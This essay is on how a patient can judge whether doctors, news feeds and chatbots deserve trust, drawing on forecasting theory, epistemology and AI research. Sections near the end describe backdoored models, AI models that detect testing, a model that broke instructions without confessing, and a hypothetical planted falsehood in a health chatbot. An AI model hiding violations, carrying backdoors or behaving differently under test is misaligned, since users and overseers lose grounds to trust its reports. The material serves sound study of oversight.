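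Under their rules, a failure still had to show up on some particular day. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proved that Bob could pass even if Alice saw an infinite record before giving her verdict, provided her rule belonged to a very broad mathematical class, the Borel functions. Shmaya also proved that some tests outside this class can defeat Bob, but the proof relies on the axiom of choice and doesn't give Alice a procedure she could carry out.

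The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The test very rarely fails someone who states the true probabilities, whatever those probabilities are.
- Alice uses only the forecasts that Bob makes along the way, and not what he would have forecast if events had gone differently.
- Bob knows the test, or at least the odds with which Alice will choose each possible test.
- He can randomise, and the day's weather doesn't depend on how his dice fall.
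- He has as much computing power as he needs.
- Alice judges him alone, without comparing him with other forecasters.

Alice can't simply demand a Brier score below 0.1, because a forecaster who gives the true probabilities must pass the test, whatever those probabilities are. If rain really were a coin toss, an informed forecaster would say 50%, score 0.25 and fail. A patient can be less fair to a doctor. If his honest answer to every question is "fifty-fifty", she loses little by dismissing him, even if nobody could do better.

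She also doesn't have to announce what she will check. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single method lets Bob pass every test of this kind, so he needs some idea of which one she will use. Apart from special cases such as calibration, the theorems prove that a method exists but don't show Bob how to find it. They establish that passing a known test need not be evidence of knowledge, but they don't establish that real forecasters pass this way.

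### How a tester can do better

Alice could ask Bob at the start for a complete theory, with a forecast for every possible course of the weather. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test of such theories that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. The paper does not claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. The patient can similarly ask her doctor, before the blood test, what he would conclude from a high result and from a normal one, so that it is harder for him to fit his explanation to the result.

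Even if Alice knows something about the weather, she may also need an infinite record to catch a forecaster who knows nothing. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, suppose she knows that the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with tosses of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. With any finite record, Bob can still pass her test without knowing anything. With an infinite record he can't be sure of passing, though by Shmaya's theorem he could be if Alice didn't know that the order was uninformative.

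A second forecaster helps more in practice. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a cross-calibration test, which looks separately at each combination of forecasts. On days when one forecaster says 40% and another says 30%, the long-run share of rainy days can't match both forecasts. If it rained on 40 of 100 such days, the likelihood ratio would be about 9.6 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster (0.4^40 × 0.6^60 divided by 0.3^40 × 0.7^60). After 200 days at the same rate, it would be about 90 to 1.

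A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass this test in the long run, whatever the others do. When he is tested alongside an ignorant forecaster, the ignorant one fails for all but a small set of the ways the weather might work. Sandroni and Shmaya caution that "small" in results of this type is a topological term, not a probability, so Alice can't use it to work out the odds of exposing the ignorant forecaster.

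Comparing forecasters works less well if none of them is informed. *Manipulability of comparative tests* (2009) proves that when a test rarely rejects the true probabilities, several ignorant forecasters working independently can all produce forecasts that are likely to pass, however events turn out. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version of their test that two ignorant forecasters almost never pass together, but it also fails some forecasters who know the true probabilities. If the patient's doctor and chatbot have both passed a comparison, that alone doesn't show that either is informed.

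*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) has Alice compete against Bob. She starts with her own opinion of how the weather might work and updates it every day. Bob passes only if his forecasts eventually make the actual weather more probable than hers did, and if they keep differing enough from hers. Without the second condition, he could make a few wild guesses until luck put him ahead, then copy her forecasts forever. The two conditions together make an ignorant forecaster certain to fail, at least according to Alice's initial opinion.

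The drawback is that Alice sometimes fails a real expert. This happens when her own forecasts approach the truth so quickly that the expert's forecasts no longer differ from them, and by then she hardly needs him. Stewart's test suggests that the patient can write down her own guess before she asks the doctor a question whose answer she will eventually see. If his answers are no more accurate than her guesses over a year, his record shows little expertise, even if he was usually right.

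Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra instead limited Bob's computing power. They found tests that an ignorant Bob could pass only by solving problems too hard for any practical computer.

### Records built in order to be spent

Bob knew nothing and wanted to pass every time, but a source who knows the truth can do more damage by being right for years and then lying once.

During the Second World War, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol García sent reports from London to German intelligence. He worked for MI5, the British security service, which called him Garbo, but the Germans believed he was their spy. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented more than two dozen agents who supposedly reported to him. Much of what he sent was true, but it was either harmless or too late to be useful. In 1942 he wrote a letter warning of the Allied landings in North Africa, and the British made sure it arrived after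 the troops had landed.

Early on 6 June 1944, the Allies let Garbo try to warn the Germans by radio that the invasion of France was under way. The German operator in Madrid didn't answer for hours, and by then the landings had begun. The failed warning made Garbo look more reliable. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept strong forces around Calais for weeks, and in July they told him he would receive the Iron Cross.

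Garbo's contribution to this is uncertain, because the Allies supported the same story with other double agents, false radio traffic and dummy landing craft. The Germans could compare his reports with those of their other spies in Britain, but MI5 controlled practically all of those spies.

Garbo's record was good evidence that he was not lazy or incompetent, but almost no evidence that he was loyal, because a double agent would have sent the same harmless truths. To test his loyalty, the Germans needed true reports that arrived in time to harm the Allies, which MI5 would have refused to send.

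The same reasoning applies to a health chatbot whose maker plans to mislead people about one profitable drug. A patient can't detect the plan from correct answers about other drugs, however many she collects. She would learn more from one question whose truthful answer would lose the company money. A longer record of correct answers may even make the lie more tempting to the company, because more people will believe it.

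Garbo knew which reports mattered, and AI models can sometimes detect when someone is testing them, as OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reported in September 2025.

### When everyone follows the best record

Huang asked whether honest people with perfect access to one another's records would do well by following those with the best records. In her computer simulation, a group of scientists tries to work out how often a coin lands heads. They choose between six possibilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, updates her opinion and predicts the next toss. Some update more carefully than others. Everyone can see each scientist's average Brier score so far.

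In one version, the scientists rank one another by these scores but form their opinions from their own tosses alone. In the other, each scientist also consults the colleagues with the best records, between the top 5% and the top half of the group, and blends their average opinion with her own. Huang ran the simulation 600 times.

Taking advice made the scientists less accurate on average. It also weakened the link between reputation and accuracy, so outsiders would have had less reason to trust the most consulted scientists.

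Early on, a few scientists have good records through luck, and the others adopt their opinions, including the mistakes. Longer records do little to correct these mistakes, because by then the opinions have become so similar that their scores barely differ. Suppose the chance of heads is 70%, and one scientist predicts 70% while another predicts 72%. Their Brier scores will differ by only 0.0004 on average, and it would take roughly 8,000 tosses for the better scientist to be clearly ahead.

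Huang tested this explanation by changing one thing at a time. When the scientists waited until the 51st round before taking any advice, accuracy rose sharply once they began. The link between reputation and accuracy was as strong at that point as without advice, but it weakened again as their opinions converged. When half the scientists chose their advisers at random, including some bad ones, both measures improved, but accuracy rose much less than when the scientists waited to take advice.

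A patient with high blood pressure can't wait for 50 more trials, and a new specialist has no long record to consult. Choosing advisers at random also requires some people to accept worse advice for the good of the group.

The model leaves out most of what scientists do, and Huang says it can't show how often this happens in real research. She suggests psychology as a possible case. Early findings on priming, the idea that subtle cues can change people's behaviour, shaped a lot of later work before other researchers failed to reproduce some of them.

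Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman reached a more hopeful result in 2022 with a similar model. People in their model also gather evidence and consult one another, but they learn whom to consult by trial and error, becoming a little more likely to return to an adviser after each success. Over time, the most reliable people came to depend on their own observations, and the others learned to consult them.

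Huang attributes the contrast to three differences. Bruner and Holman's learners change their habits slowly, so early luck has less influence. They see only the results of the advisers they consulted, whereas her scientists see the full ranking at once and converge on the same few leaders. They can also learn how many advisers to use, which her scientists can't. A patient who tries a doctor's advice on small matters for several years before relying on it for a large one is closer to Bruner and Holman's model, while a patient who picks this month's top-rated doctor from a website is closer to Huang's.

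## What self-evaluation can and cannot establish

A new specialist or a newly released chatbot has no track record to evaluate. A patient may then ask the source to check itself, or check her own reasoning for signs that someone has misled her. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* retells the philosopher Jonathan Vogel's story of Roxanne, a driver who tests her car's fuel gauge in much the same way. Roxanne doesn't know whether the gauge works. Each day she reads it, concludes that the tank is as full as the gauge shows, and notes that the gauge and the tank agree. After many days the gauge has a perfect record, so she infers that it is reliable.

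Roxanne's reasoning is called bootstrapping, which means using a source's own outputs to conclude that the source is reliable. She never checked the fuel level with a dipstick, so a broken gauge would have produced the same perfect record. Few drivers would make this mistake, but it is easier to make with a chatbot. A patient makes it when she asks a chatbot ten questions about her drug and then has it mark its own answers.

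### Why circular support is hard to rule out

Vogel meant the story as an objection to reliabilism. If the gauge happens to work, reliabilism seems to count Roxanne's belief about the tank as justified every day, although she has never tested the gauge. She can then deduce each day that the gauge was right, and generalise that it is reliable. Blaming the generalisation doesn't solve the problem, because if Roxanne somehow knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, a single reading would be enough to "prove" that it was always right.

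Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, found the same pattern in our trust in our own senses. If a friend says there is a goldfinch outside the window, the obvious way to check his eyesight is to look. Even if a camera recorded the scene, someone would have to look at the photograph. An argument from such checks doesn't include the reliability of eyesight among its premises, but nobody could accept those premises without already trusting eyesight.

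Alston thought that an argument of this kind can still justify its conclusion. If people may believe what they see without first showing that their eyes are reliable, their observations are justified, and so is what they infer from them. Demanding a reason to trust the eyes would start an endless chain of reasons. But he also held that the argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts the source, because that person won't accept the premises. For the same reason, it can't persuade a patient who suspects her chatbot.

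Unlike a chatbot, eyesight also has no real substitute. Alston called a source basic if every good argument for its reliability has to draw on the source itself. A fuel gauge isn't basic, because you can check the fuel level with a dipstick. Most of what a chatbot tells a patient can also be checked another way.

Stewart Cohen named this difficulty "the problem of easy knowledge". He calls knowledge "basic" if a person can get it from a source before knowing that the source is reliable, and *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* lists Alston and Goldman among the many philosophers who allow for it. In *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, Cohen (2010) imagines testing his own colour vision. When someone holds up a card that looks red, he concludes that it is red and that his vision worked. He repeats this with more cards and gets a perfect score.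 Cohen objects that he knew before the first card that he would pass.

Vogel would ban using a rule of reasoning to establish that the same rule is reliable. He would accept the perfect score and block only the step from the score to reliability. Cohen replies by imagining an oracle who tells him that his vision is reliable if it ever works a certain number of times in a row. The oracle's statement and the score together entail that his vision is reliable, so Vogel would have to either forbid a conclusion that follows logically from two justified beliefs or reject the score too.

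Jonathan Weisberg proposed a different restriction, that a person can't reach a conclusion through an intermediate step if her starting evidence doesn't support that conclusion by itself. "The card looks red" is no evidence that anyone's colour vision works, so the test can't show that it does. Cohen points out that this restriction would let someone believe that the card looks red and that it is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its real one. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think Weisberg's ban is too broad and that modest restrictions would be enough.

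Philosophers have not settled which step is wrong. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) explains that if a method is legitimate, it is hard to say why it shouldn't certify itself.

### What a self-check can show

Titelbaum gives the user a rule she can apply to an investigation as a whole. If an investigation can't undermine a claim, it can't support the claim either. He calls a violation of this rule a "no-lose investigation," in which the investigator knows in advance that nothing will count against the claim, yet would end up justified in believing it if it were true.

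In his example, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he doesn't. The stories happen to be true, but the king learns nothing from them, because he would have heard the same sort of stories if the jester had no conquests.

Suppose a patient asks her chatbot whether anyone has told it to play down side effects. If a chatbot with no such orders and a chatbot following them would both answer "no", the likelihood ratio is 1, so the answer gives her no evidence about which one she is using. A source's own assurance is no reason to trust it when an honest source and a corrupt one would give the same assurance.

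Familiarity can create the same illusion. In an example from Weisberg, a reader who knows that a newspaper is reliable reads its first sentence, believes it, and becomes slightly more confident in the second. Cohen explains that the reader shouldn't become more confident, because the reader already expected the first sentence to be true and got no new evidence that it was. Similarly, relying on a chatbot for a year without checking it gives no more reason to trust it.

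A self-check can still expose a fault. If Roxanne drives 300 miles without refuelling and the needle hasn't moved, the gauge is faulty. Cohen accepts that his card test would have been informative if the colours had kept changing in front of him. The value of passing a self-check depends on which faults would have caused a failure.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024) describe a self-check for language models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They asked a model the same question several times and measured how much the meaning of its answers varied. Averaged over many models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer came with more variation than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. But the method detects only errors that vary from one answer to the next, so it can miss a falsehood that the model learned in training and repeats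 consistently.

Suppose a patient asks an AI the same question in two new chats and gets the same answer. As an invented example, say this happens with 95% of true answers, 30% of hallucinations and 95% of planted falsehoods. Repetition is then about three times as likely with a true answer as with a hallucination, but equally likely with a true answer and a planted falsehood, so it can't help the patient distinguish those two.

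### Changes of mind that should not be predictable

A user can also check how her own beliefs change over time. On average, a reasonable person can't predict the direction of her next change of mind. If she expected next week's articles to make her more confident that her drug is safe, she would have reason to be more confident today.

She can still think her confidence will probably rise slightly, as long as the chance of a larger fall balances it. If she is 80% sure that the drug is safe and a decisive trial reports next month, there is an 80% chance that her confidence will rise by 20 points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 80, so the average change is zero.

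Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, add a second test, which concerns the size of the changes. They square each change in a person's belief and add up the squares to measure movement. For uncertainty, they multiply the probability that a claim is true by the probability that it is false. For someone who updates by Bayes' rule, the two are equal in expectation:

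expected total of squared changes = expected fall in uncertainty

A patient who starts at 50% has an uncertainty of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Her uncertainty falls to zero once she is certain either way, so her expected movement is 0.25. If a single report settles the question, her belief moves by 0.5, which squared is 0.25.

The total is the same if she gets there in two stages. Say a first report takes her to 80% or 20%, with equal chances, and a second one settles the matter. The first change contributes 0.3², or 0.09. From 80%, there is an 80% chance of a further move of 0.2 and a 20% chance of a reversal of 0.8:

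0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

Starting from 20% gives the same figure, and 0.09 plus 0.16 is 0.25. On any one question her movement would be either 0.13 or 0.73, so the test works only when averaged over many questions.

A person who keeps swinging between opinions without settling has too much movement, while one who becomes confident in many small steps has too little. A one-sided feed can produce the second pattern. For example, a news app might show the patient one favourable article about her drug each week, raising her confidence from 50% to 90% in eight steps of five points. Her movement would be 8 × 0.05², or 0.02, while her uncertainty would fall by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09.

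One steady rise in confidence that a drug is safe doesn't prove that the app is slanted. Honest evidence of safety often builds this way, as months pass without a report of liver failure. But a reasonable person who starts at 50% has at most a 5 in 9 chance of ever reaching 90%, because a higher chance would raise her average future belief above 50%. If she started at 50% on each of ten unrelated drugs and became 90% sure that every one was safe, then by her own starting estimates, honest evidence had less than a 0.3% chance of producing that result.

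Those starting estimates may be wrong. If most drugs are safe and she began each one at 50%, honest evidence would also push her estimates upwards. She may also weigh the evidence badly. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial market data. A failed test is therefore a reason to check the feed, but it doesn't establish that anyone tampered with it.

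A careful tamperer can also pass the test. He could mix in unfavourable articles that later turn out to be mistaken, so that her confidence rises and falls as it would with honest news. If he also controls what she sees as the outcome, for example by forging a ruling from the regulator, her beliefs will settle at the right speed on whatever he has chosen. The test shows whether she responded sensibly to what she saw but, like Roxanne's record, not whether what she saw was accurate.

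### The test applied to language models

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the first of these tests to six language models. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The models reasoned about forecasting questions, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. A second model read each stage of the reasoning and estimated how strongly it favoured a "yes".

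The score measures how well the starting belief predicts the change. At a score of 0.1, two questions that start 50 points apart move a further 5 points apart, on average, with each step of reasoning. A reasoner with no such tendency would score zero. When the models reasoned step by step, they tended to grow more confident in their first guess. The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject, and averaged about 0.04 on forecasting and 0.10 on the disputed opinions.

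Telling the models to think critically barely helped, lowering the average score only from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, He and colleagues found no significant entrenchment, but they did find it in many debates about scientific papers.

Random errors in measuring the first belief can't easily explain the result. A first measurement that was too high by chance would usually be followed by a lower one, which would push the score below zero. On the forecasting questions, combinations with more entrenchment were also less accurate. He et al. could not show the same link for the paper decisions, perhaps because those decisions are inconsistent.

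Nobody had tampered with these models, so drift in a model's reasoning isn't a sign of interference. The experiment did not include searches for new evidence, and the models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are no longer current. The result gives users a reason not to count growing confidence over a long stretch of reasoning as extra evidence.

The score would also miss tampering that made every answer drift by the same amount. If someone altered a model so that every answer about a company's drugs drifted upwards by five points, the score would be zero, because the change would be the same wherever the model started. A tester would have to look at the average change as well to find it.

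### When to distrust your future self

The rule that a reasonable person can't predict her next change of mind is closely related to the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. In symbols, where Cr₀ is a person's confidence now and Cr₁ her confidence later:

Cr₀(A, given that Cr₁(A) = r) = r

If a patient learned today that she would be 90% sure next month that the drug is safe, she should be 90% sure now. Under this principle, her future self counts as an expert who has seen everything she has seen and more.

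It fails for someone who expects to be misled. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, discusses an example from David Christensen, in which a drug called LSQ makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is about to take LSQ knows what she will believe, but that is no reason to believe it now. Briggs therefore limits the principle to people who are certain that they will receive only true evidence and will update on it correctly. Hardly anyone meets that condition, so Briggs also gives a corrected version:

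confidence now = r − D

D is the amount by which the person expects her later confidence to exceed what true evidence would support. In one case, you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a coin landed, and you know that he could talk you into complete certainty either way. If you learn that you will become certain of heads, you should be 95% sure of heads now, because there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 50% chance that he is right if he doesn't. Your later confidence will be 100%, so D is 5 points.

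The patient can make the same correction for her news app. Say she is at 50%, and thinks there is a 1 in 7 chance that the app is slanted. Honest news would take her to 90% or 10%, with equal chances, and slanted news would take her to 90% whatever the truth. Of the cases in which she ends at 90%, three-quarters then involve honest news and one-quarter slanted news, which has told her nothing:

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

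D is 10 points, so she should treat a future "90%" as 80%. She has to work this out in advance, because by the time she reaches 90%, the app may also have persuaded her that her suspicion was silly.

Van Fraassen defended his principle by showing that a bookmaker could guarantee a profit from anyone who broke it. Briggs replies that a guaranteed loss doesn't always show that a person's beliefs are inconsistent, because it can instead show that she doubts her future judgement, which is sensible before a dose of LSQ. *Diachronic Dutch Books* argues that many of the examples Briggs collects need adjusting before they work, but agrees that a person can break the principle without being incoherent.

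### How well people notice that someone has influenced them

People often don't notice when someone has interfered with their choices, and still explain those choices fluently. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting suspicions they voiced only afterwards. Some gave reasons that fitted only the wrong photograph, such as liking earrings that the person they had chosen wasn't wearing.

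The researchers call this choice blindness. They found few differences in detail, emotion or certainty between people's explanations of the swapped photographs and explanations of real choices. A person's convincing account of her reasons is therefore poor evidence that the choice was her own.

Choosing between strangers' faces had few consequences, and people might pay more attention to things they care about. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested this in 2012 with a survey on moral questions. After people had rated the statements, a hidden slip of paper reversed the meaning of two of them. When the researchers asked 160 participants to read out and explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

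People are also confident that bias affects others more than themselves, like the trainee doctors who thought gifts influenced only their colleagues. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot in 2002. In one of their studies, people who had rated themselves better than average read about the tendency to do so. Afterwards, 63% said their ratings had been accurate, and another 13% said they had been too modest. In a 2015 study by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues, only one of 661 adults claimed to be more biased than the average person. Since nearly everyone gives the same answer, a patient learns almost nothing by asking an expert whether he is biased.

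AI systems can also shift opinions without people noticing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set to suggest sentence continuations that favoured one side. These participants argued for that side more often, and their own opinions in a survey afterwards were also closer to it. Most didn't notice that the assistant was biased.

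Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), with 2,582 people and topics such as the death penalty. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's. Reading similar suggestions as a fixed text had less effect, so the shift didn't come only from seeing the arguments. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

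These experiments measured opinions soon after the writing task, so they don't establish how long the shift lasts. They do show that asking yourself "Has this influenced me?" is a weak test, because Jakesch and colleagues found the influence by comparing people who had used different assistants, which no single user can do from memory.

### What AI models can report about themselves

The most common self-report from a model is its confidence in an answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models could estimate quite well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were right. Later training can damage this ability. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on one test rose from under 1 percentage point to about 7 points after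 it was trained to be a helpful assistant. On *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard questions, GPT-4o got about 3% right but expressed high confidence in nearly all its answers.

A model's confidence is a poor test for tampering. Low confidence can indicate that the model is guessing, but a model that has thoroughly learned a planted falsehood isn't guessing. If its confidence in the falsehood is the same as its confidence in true claims, that confidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence of whether a claim was planted.

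A more direct approach is to interfere with a model and see whether it reports the interference. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, which make up its internal state. Lindsey recorded the pattern of numbers that goes with a concept, such as bread, and added it to the model's state during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model he might do this, and asked whether it noticed anything.

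At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the interference and named the concept about 20% of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without interference. By the rule of three, its true false alarm rate could still be up to about 3%, so a report of interference is at least 6 or 7 times as likely when there is interference as when there is none. Silence is only 1.25 times as likely without interference as with it (1 divided by 0.8).

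Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also inserted the matching concept into the model's earlier internal state, it accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes made up a reason for it. This check might therefore miss tampering by someone who could alter both the reply and the internal state.

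*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Ely Hahami and colleagues, December 2025) reports a similar success rate of about 20% for a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The ability largely disappeared when the researchers asked about the interference in other ways, although the model could often judge how strong it was. *Latent Introspection* (Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, 2026) found that an open model from the Qwen family almost always denied any interference, even though its internal state contained clear signs of it. After the model was given an accurate explanation of how such self-detection might work, its hit rate rose from 0.3% to roughly 40%, while false alarms rose by less than one percentage point. Even at a 40% hit rate, a model is less than twice as likely to report nothing when there is no interference as when there is some.

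Models can also describe behaviour that training has given them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices, with no text describing the choices as risky. The models then described themselves as bold or risk-seeking. Other models, trained to write insecure code, reported that their code was insecure.

The researchers also gave some models a backdoor and asked them whether their behaviour depended on a particular feature of the prompt. These models were more likely to answer yes than similar models in which the feature made no difference. But by default they could not name the trigger when asked an open question. A user would have to guess the trigger before asking about it, and an attacker who can train a backdoor into a model can probably also train the model to deny it.

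OpenAI has tried directly training a model to report honestly on its own behavior. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 Thinking follow each answer with a confession stating whether the answer had complied with its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a violation carried no penalty. On tests designed to elicit misbehavior, the model confessed to about three-quarters of its violations on average.

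OpenAI also reported that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Those cases include ones in which the model complied, so the figure is lower than the share of violations it failed to confess. If the model confesses to three-quarters of its violations and never confesses wrongly, it is four times as likely to report no violation when it has complied as when it has not. False confessions would lower that ratio slightly.

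The confessions failed mostly when the model didn't detect that it had done anything wrong. A chatbot that relies on a false study about the patient's drug would likewise have nothing to confess, because it would have followed its instructions and reported what its sources say. Confessions are also of little use against tampering by the model's owner, who decides what the model learns to confess.

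### Records that the source cannot rewrite

A note written before the influence began is a better record of what someone thought then than memory or introspection, because memory adjusts to what happened. In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had occurred.

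The patient's note might read: "3 March. I'm 60% sure that fewer than 1 in 1,000 people get serious liver injury, based on the two-year trial and my doctor. A warning from the regulator would take me below 20%." She should save the pages she relied on, since a website can change or disappear. The note records her reasons as well as the number, so if she is 90% sure in June, she can check what she has learned since March. If she has found only more articles that repeat the same trial, she should go back towards 60%.

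She should keep the note where the source can't edit it, on paper or in a file the chatbot can't open. An assistant that stores and summarises her notes could attribute an opinion to her she never held, and the choice blindness experiments suggest she might defend it.

With enough notes, she can test for drift. She counts each change of mind as positive if it moved her towards what the source would want her to believe, and negative if it moved her away. If her changes typically vary by about 20 points, the average of 20 unrelated changes has a standard error of 20 ÷ √20, or about 4.5 points, so an average of +10 would be hard to explain by chance. She can also compare this average with her changes on questions in which the source has no stake. If those drift just as much, her own habits are a more likely cause than the source.

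Some of the notes should cover questions that someone outside the source's control will settle, such as whether the regulator will add a liver warning by December or what her next blood test will show. She should then get the answers directly from the regulator or the laboratory, not from a summary by the chatbot she is testing.

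## Inspecting sources and systems from outside

The patient's notes may show that a source is pushing her opinions one way, but not how. Someone who could look inside the source might find out. A chatbot is easier to inspect than a doctor in one respect, because its developer can give an inspector a copy of its weights. But programmers have known since the 1970s that an inspector can read every line of a program and still miss what it does.

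### A change that no reader of the code can find

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the best-known example in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into an executable, the instructions that the computer runs. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a second password that he knew.

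Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration. Whenever the compiler translated its own source code, it put both alterations into the new compiler. An attacker has to translate the altered source code only once. He can then delete both alterations from it, and every later compiler will still contain them. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

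Translating the clean source code again doesn't help, because the corrupt compiler does the translating. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a remedy that Henry Spencer had sketched in 1998. It requires a second compiler from somewhere else. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was supposedly built from its own source code, the inspector takes three steps:

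1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, which produces a new compiler.
2. Translate the same source code again with this new compiler.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect executable.

The compiler from step 1 won't match the suspect, because two compilers turn the same source code into different instructions. But it should behave as the source code specifies, so in step 2 it should produce exactly the same file as an untampered original would. If the suspect contains Thompson's alterations, the result of step 2 will lack them and will differ from the suspect.

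The method assumes that the second compiler understands the source code in the same way as the first, and that the suspect's source code describes a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. The inspector also needs trustworthy copies of the source code and a trustworthy way to run the steps and compare the files. Most importantly, the second compiler must not contain an alteration that affects this particular translation, though it can be slow or even malicious in other ways. Wheeler asks for "justified confidence" on this point rather than proof, because an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in matching ways.

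Wheeler proved that, under these assumptions, a match means that the source code and the executable correspond. He also tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in industrial use, and one that had been corrupted on purpose. A match doesn't show that the source code is harmless, so someone still has to read it. A mismatch can also have a harmless cause. Wheeler often couldn't rebuild a program exactly, even with its original compiler, because its makers had not recorded every setting.

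Nobody can do the same for the patient's chatbot. Its training data is the nearest thing to source code, but an inspector would have to repeat the training, which costs many millions of dollars for a large model and generally doesn't produce identical weights. Inspectors of AI systems therefore use several weaker methods.

### Signed pictures and recordings

An inspector can check a file rather than the system that made it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to pictures, video and other files. A camera or editing program that follows the standard records what made the file and how someone edited it. It adds a hash, a short number that changes if the file does, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that nobody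 has altered the file or the record since.

A valid signature is evidence that the holder of the key signed the file, but not that the contents are true. If the drug's manufacturer films an actor in a white coat calling the drug safe, the company can sign the film, and it will pass every check. The patient does learn that the film came from the manufacturer, which is a good reason to discount it.

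Signing can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that a Nikon camera would sign a picture it hadn't taken.

A more common problem is that the record doesn't reach the viewer. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, but only in the description, where few would look. That month, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of the 516 AI-generated posts in its test.

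The patient therefore learns very little from a missing record. If 2% of honest pictures reach her with a record and no fakes do, the likelihood ratio of honest to fake for a picture without one is 0.98, which hardly changes the odds.

### Whether citations support the answer

Citations let a user do some of the inspecting herself, provided that they lead to real pages and she opens them.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested how chatbots use news sources by having journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (EBU, 2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. In 31%, the attributions were missing, misleading or wrong, and 20% contained major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems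 in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

The broadcasters are in the news business themselves and want regulators to act, so they may have been harsh in judging how other companies' products treat the news. The evaluation took place in June and July 2025, according to a BBC/EBU toolkit, so newer models have probably replaced the ones tested. But Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości*, reports that a Polish organisation that studies newspaper readership repeated the study and presented similar results in January 2026.

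For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 Google searches on trending topics in March and April 2026. An AI summary appeared for 13.7% of all searches but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, so a patient who types "Is this drug safe for the liver?" is quite likely to get one. The researchers split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages Google cited for it. The pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%.

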